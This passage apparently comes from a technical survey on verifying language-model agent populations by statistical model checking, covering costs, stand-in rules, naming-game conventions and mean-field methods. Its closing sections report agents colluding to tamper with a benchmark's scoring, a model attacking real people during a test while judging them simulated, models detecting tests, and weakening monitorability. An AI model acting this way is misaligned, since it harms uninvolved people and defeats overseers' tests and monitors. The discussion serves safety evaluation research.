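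As with the Island Model, a t-test that finds no difference does not prove that two averages are equal. To support equality, an analyst has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within it. If 20 runs were just enough for a margin of 5 points, a margin of 0.3 points would take about 5,000 runs.

The task was also one that a written rule already solved, and the prompts left little room for surprises. Blando and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most likely output, so it should nearly always give the same answer to the same prompt. The prompt depended only on the agent's colour and on an ordered list of up to eight sentences, each one of two. That gives

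2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2⁸ = 511

possible lists for each colour, or 1,022 prompts in all. At the simulation's average of 7.3 seconds per call, the team could have tried every one in about two hours. If all the answers were right, and stayed the same when repeated, the language-model agent would be equivalent to the original one, and so would a board full of them.

This shortcut depends on the agent having no memory and on each neighbour sending one of only two possible sentences. If each of eight neighbours could send any of 1,000 sentences, there would be 10²⁴ possible lists of messages, and sampling would be the only option.

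### The cost of a whole population

In the experiment the agent made 61 calls per run, one for the starting position and one for each step. If all 320 agents were language models and the computer handled one call at a time, 20 runs would take

20 × 320 × 61 × 7.3 seconds ≈ 33 days.

Twenty runs were enough to estimate the share of happy agents because it hardly varied between runs. Estimating a probability usually takes more. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the Okamoto bound requires 738 runs, which would take 3.3 years. The Clopper-Pearson method requires about 400, or 1.8 years, but for a margin of 0.01 it requires 9,701, or 44 years. Answering a yes-or-no question takes fewer runs. Wald's sequential test, with the settings used earlier for the swarm, averages about 50 runs when the true probability is 0.95, which would take 83 days.

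Parallel computing shortens the wait without reducing the number of calls. The 738 runs need 14.4 million calls, and a service that handled 1,000 at once would finish them in about 29 hours. Calls within a step can overlap if all agents decide at the same moment, but each step has to wait for the one before, so each run takes at least about seven and a half minutes. A sequential test that counts results as they arrive will favour runs that end quickly, and a population that agrees early may well finish before one that never agrees. To avoid this bias, the checker has to fix the order of the runs in advance and wait for the slow ones.

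### Cheaper stand-ins for the agents

Replacing the language model with a simpler decision rule removes most of the cost. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) asks a language model for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to them, and simulates the society with the formula in place of the model. One test case was EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Collecting 3,000 decisions cost $0.44.

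The original EconAgent paper reported a correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and wage inflation. Itkin's stand-ins gave −0.67 when fitted to a DeepSeek model that had to reason before answering, and −0.78 and −0.84 when fitted to related models. When the first model answered without reasoning, the correlation was −0.43 with one wording of the prompt and +0.04 with another. A stand-in therefore represents one model with one prompt, and analysts have to refit it when either changes.

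Itkin also tried households that decide whether to work by tossing a coin. They produced a correlation of −0.998 between unemployment and output, where the original study had reported −0.918 as a sign of realism. In that model, output follows almost directly from the number of people working, so the correlation gives no information about the households' decisions. Anyone who checks a property of a language-model population can first test whether random agents also satisfy it. If they do, the property is not evidence about the language model.

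How accurately a single average agent can stand in for a population depends on what the real agents observe. If every agent reacts to the same published figure, individual differences average out, and the error shrinks as 1/√N for N agents. If each community of agents shares its own misreading of the figure, the error falls only with more communities, not with more agents in each. Itkin predicted this pattern in advance, and it held for 12 of 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. Another error arises when agents' responses are strongly curved, because the average response to several signals then differs from the response to the average signal. For one model's decisions about work, this left an error of 0.018 at every population size from 100 to 3,200 agents.

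If a statistical model checker samples stand-ins for the language models, its guarantee applies to the language models only if the analyst can bound the difference between the two. Suppose each agent chooses between two options, and in every situation the stand-in's probability of choosing either one is within η of the language model's. Over a run with D decisions, the probability that the run has any given property then differs by at most D × η. A run with 320 agents and 61 decisions each has D = 19,520, so keeping the total error below 0.01 would require η to be below about one in two million. This is a worst case, and real errors may largely cancel out, but assuming so requires evidence.

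### Reusing runs

Another way to reduce the number of runs needed is to simulate parts of a system once and combine the results. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues did this for a simulated car with a neural-network driver in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (October 2026). They recorded 1,000 runs on each of four kinds of road (straight, curve, intersection and roundabout) and used them to estimate how the car would do on seven routes built from the same pieces, without driving the routes.

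One of their requirements allows at most one near-stop per journey. The state of a monitor for this rule is the number of near-stops so far, and this is all that the next piece of road needs to know about the past. Suppose the car has no near-stop on the straight with probability 0.7 and exactly one with probability 0.25, and that the figures for the intersection are 0.6 and 0.3. The probability that it keeps the rule over both is

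0.7 × (0.6 + 0.3) + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.78.

However, the car may enter an intersection faster after a straight than it did in the separate test. The method again uses importance sampling to correct for this, giving more weight to recorded runs whose starting speed, position and so on are common at the end of the previous piece.

For a rule against staying slow for too long, the estimates were within about 0.05 of those from 1,000 complete journeys on all seven routes. The estimates from complete journeys have a margin of error of about 0.03, so chance could explain most of these gaps. The largest gap across all four requirements was 0.116, which is too large for chance to explain. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to a poor match between the end of one piece and the recorded starts of the next.

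The method assumes that the driver reacts only to the current state. A language-model agent reacts to all the text in its context, so the state would have to include the whole conversation. The correction also relies on estimating how common each starting state is, which is feasible for a few measurements such as speed and heading but not for the conversations of 320 agents. The technique is therefore more promising for missions divided into phases, where agents start each phase with only a short written summary of what came before.

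### Contracts between parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a claim instead of a run. Each part of a system comes with a contract, which states what the part guarantees if its surroundings meet a stated assumption. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three such parts for a single agent, with a care-home robot as their example. One check confirms that the robot's plan follows the user's instructions and the home's policies. The next confirms that conditions in the building are ones in which the robot may act. The last keeps its movements safe. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all of them hold together with probability at least

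p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

whether or not the failures are related. Three guarantees of 0.99 give at least 0.97.

The same arithmetic applies to many agents. For 320 agents to all keep their contracts with probability at least 0.95, it is enough for each to fail with probability below 0.016%. If the agents are identical, about 19,200 single-agent runs without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. Those runs would take 99 days, one call at a time, compared with 1.8 years for 400 runs of the full population.

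The saving depends on finding a contract that implies the collective property. This is easy for Schelling's model, because if every language-model agent classifies its neighbours correctly, the population behaves exactly like the original model, which a checker can analyse in seconds. For a market or a debate, nobody knows which individual behaviour would rule out a crash or a split, which is why people call these properties emergent. Language models are also not yet reliable at drafting the formal statements. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

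Bensalem and colleagues list the extension to several agents as an open problem. Their first check compares a plan with the instructions of one human user. It does not cover messages from other agents, which can lead an agent to a false belief even when no single message contains a harmful instruction.

### Conventions nobody chose

Researchers have studied emergent properties of language-model populations directly, mostly with the naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each propose a name for the same thing. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and its prompt does not mention the population.

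Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 agents and ten possible names, using four language models in turn. Every population settled on a single name, within 15 rounds for three of the models. Populations of 200 agents also agreed.

Some names became the group's convention far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. This bias came from how agents reacted to their memories. In one model, an agent that had said M and then Q while its partners said Q and then M, and so had failed twice, chose M next with probability 0.848. With the letters swapped throughout, an agent chose Q with probability only 0.451. Testing a single agent without memory would have missed this bias, which repeated interaction turned into a convention for the whole group.

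To study larger groups, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the language model with a lookup table, which needs no fitting. An agent that chooses between two names and remembers up to five interactions has only 1,365 possible memories. For each one, the table stores the probabilities that the model assigned to the two names. Results from agents using the table agreed closely with those from live models.

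Group size changed the outcome. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations chose the same word in 63% of runs at a small size, and in 72%, 98% and then 100% as the size grew. The threshold size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Individual Llama agents preferred one word of a pair, but groups of six or more tended towards the other. A test of 24 agents can therefore mispredict the behaviour of 10,000. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a convention formed above the threshold is not really a norm, because repeated runs no longer produce different conventions.

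Language-model populations do not always agree. Large Llama populations reached no consensus on two of the eleven word pairs. In games where agents had competing preferences, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that letting neighbours communicate made the largest agreeing group smaller for most of the open models it tested.

### From a table of decisions to a mean-field check

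The tables of Flint and colleagues are already in the form that mean-field methods need. If x_k is the share of agents whose memory is k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents whose memory changes, and the double sum adds those that arrive at k. There are 1,365 equations whether the population has a thousand agents or a billion. Flint and colleagues used them to find which conventions are stable. Fluid model checking could go further and check, for example, whether an agent that joins the population late will use the majority's word within ten interactions with probability at least 0.9.

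Opinion models offer an even simpler case. De Marzo, Castellano and García showed agents the opinions of the whole group, and Itkin repeated their measurements with newer models. Let m be the share of agents with opinion A minus the share with opinion B. An agent then picks A with probability

½ (1 + tanh(βm)),

where β measures how strongly it follows the majority. The mean-field equation is dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m. If β is below 1, the population stays divided, and if it is above 1, one opinion takes over. "At least 80% agree" corresponds to a lead of 0.6, and the equation settles above that lead only if β is greater than atanh(0.6)/0.6, or about 1.16. Itkin measured β at about 1.9 for a DeepSeek model. A population of such agents that starts with 51.5% against 48.5% should pass 80% agreement after about four rounds, in each of which an agent reconsiders once on average, and end with about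 97% on one side.

For some models, β falls as the group grows because the models have trouble judging a narrow majority in a long list of opinions. Itkin estimates that consensus breaks down at about 900 agents for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and finds no limit for three newer models. The limit for GPT-4o also disappeared when the prompt included the totals for each opinion. An engineer who used a β measured in a small group would predict agreement at sizes where there is none.

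The mean-field equation also assumes that any agent can meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, gave the agents fixed contacts instead. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair where every run reached agreement, the same word usually won in every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he":

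| Agents | "She" wins when all agents can meet | "He" wins when each agent has four contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

A mean-field check would return the wrong word here, and a larger population makes the error more certain. Agents with few contacts keep meeting the same partners, so their memories become correlated, which the mean-field equation ignores. Equations that track pairs of neighbours instead of single agents can capture some of this correlation.

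Real conversations are harder to reduce to a rule. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) compared text-based discussions with a classical model in which each agent repeatedly averages its neighbours' opinions. The classical model predicted well how quickly the agents converged, but not the opinion they reached, which depended mostly on the subject and the language models' own leanings. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that averaging predicted single steps reasonably well but got the group's final state wrong. An error of 0.01 per step, always in the same direction, can reach 0.6 after 60 steps if nothing dampens it, but stays below 0.1 if each step shrinks earlier errors by a tenth. A rule that fits individual replies therefore needs a separate test on whole discussions.

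All these rules exist because the games are small. Passaro and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark. It would be impossible to list in a table everything such an agent might have read.

### Are the runs independent?

A probability estimated by sampling describes the real population only under certain assumptions, whether the agents are live models or stand-ins. One assumption is that no run influences another. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the steps of a language-model agent depend on one another, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. This dependence invalidates the formulas if an analyst counts every step as a separate result. Counting each whole run as one result avoids the problem, but evidence then accumulates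 much more slowly.

Runs are no longer independent if something persists from one to the next, such as a shared memory file or a message on an outside website. The current link between MultiVeStA and the Python library Mesa creates a new model for every run, so modellers no longer have to clear old data by hand, but it cannot reset anything the agents changed outside the simulation.

Simulation runs can be independent even when the agents within them are not. Copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, and a simulation of the whole population automatically includes this tendency. Calculations that combine separate tests of single agents do not automatically include it, so they can understate the risk that agents fail together, as in the earlier example of a removal tool that misses the same name twice.

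### Does the model stay the same?

Blando and colleagues ran their language model on their own computer partly because an outside service might change during the experiment. Companies that deploy agents often can't control when their model changes, and providers replace models within months, so a check that takes three years would finish after the model it describes had been replaced. Bensalem and colleagues note that the contracts can stay the same after an update, but someone has to estimate their probabilities again from new runs.

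The naming-game results suggest that a model update could greatly change a population's behaviour. Choosing between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences. Testing single agents after an update could therefore reveal no change even if the population's behaviour had reversed. Flint and colleagues gave all the agents in a population the same model, so their results don't show what happens partway through an update, when agents running different versions interact.

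### Who will the agents meet?

A probability estimated by sampling also depends on which users and messages the tester chose to simulate. The result can be adjusted if real use differs only moderately from the simulation. For example, if a population fails in at most 0.1% of simulated cases, and no kind of case is more than ten times as common in real use as in the tests, then it fails in at most 1% of real cases. If the tests left out some kind of case, there is no such limit.

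Adversaries are a harder problem because they choose the cases that do the most damage. Passaro and colleagues let a population of 10,000 agents settle on a convention, then added agents that always insisted on the alternative. They looked for the smallest share of these added agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the typical share was 16% when they placed the added agents at random, 35% when they put them in the least connected positions, and 3% when they put them in the best connected ones.

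A tester who placed 300 intruders at random would see the convention survive, and more runs would only make the tester more confident that it would. There are more than 10^580 ways to choose 300 positions out of 10,000, so random sampling will not find the 300 best ones. As with schedulers that sampling cannot cover, the tester has to search for the worst case or assume one. The 50% criterion also makes the thresholds look safer than they are, because an attack with a 10% chance of success may be worth trying. Estimating the share of intruders that gives a 1% chance of success would take several times the study's 200 runs per setting.

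### Do agents behave the same way in tests and in use?

Unlike a simulated robot, a language model can often tell that it is in a simulation, and the prompts in these experiments do little to hide this. The prompt in the Schelling experiment begins by telling the model that it is an agent in a simulation for scientific research. In the naming game, Flint and colleagues asked the model to forecast what "Player 1" would do, partly so that its safety training would not interfere. The tables therefore record the model's forecasts, and an agent playing for its own user might choose differently.

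Some models also raise the possibility of a test themselves. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the language model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people uninvolved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that suspects a test could behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can be hurt, so the test would not show how it acts in use.

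If a tester sees no failure in 1,000 runs, this normally supports a failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence. But if the agent suspected a test in 90% of the runs, only the other 100 show how it acts when it does not suspect one, and they support a limit of about 3%. That limit assumes the agent mentions every suspicion in its written reasoning, which monitors read to follow its plans. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. With ten agents, runs in which none suspects a test would be rarer still, and one agent could share its suspicion with the others.

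Failures in tests still matter when a model suspects it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.
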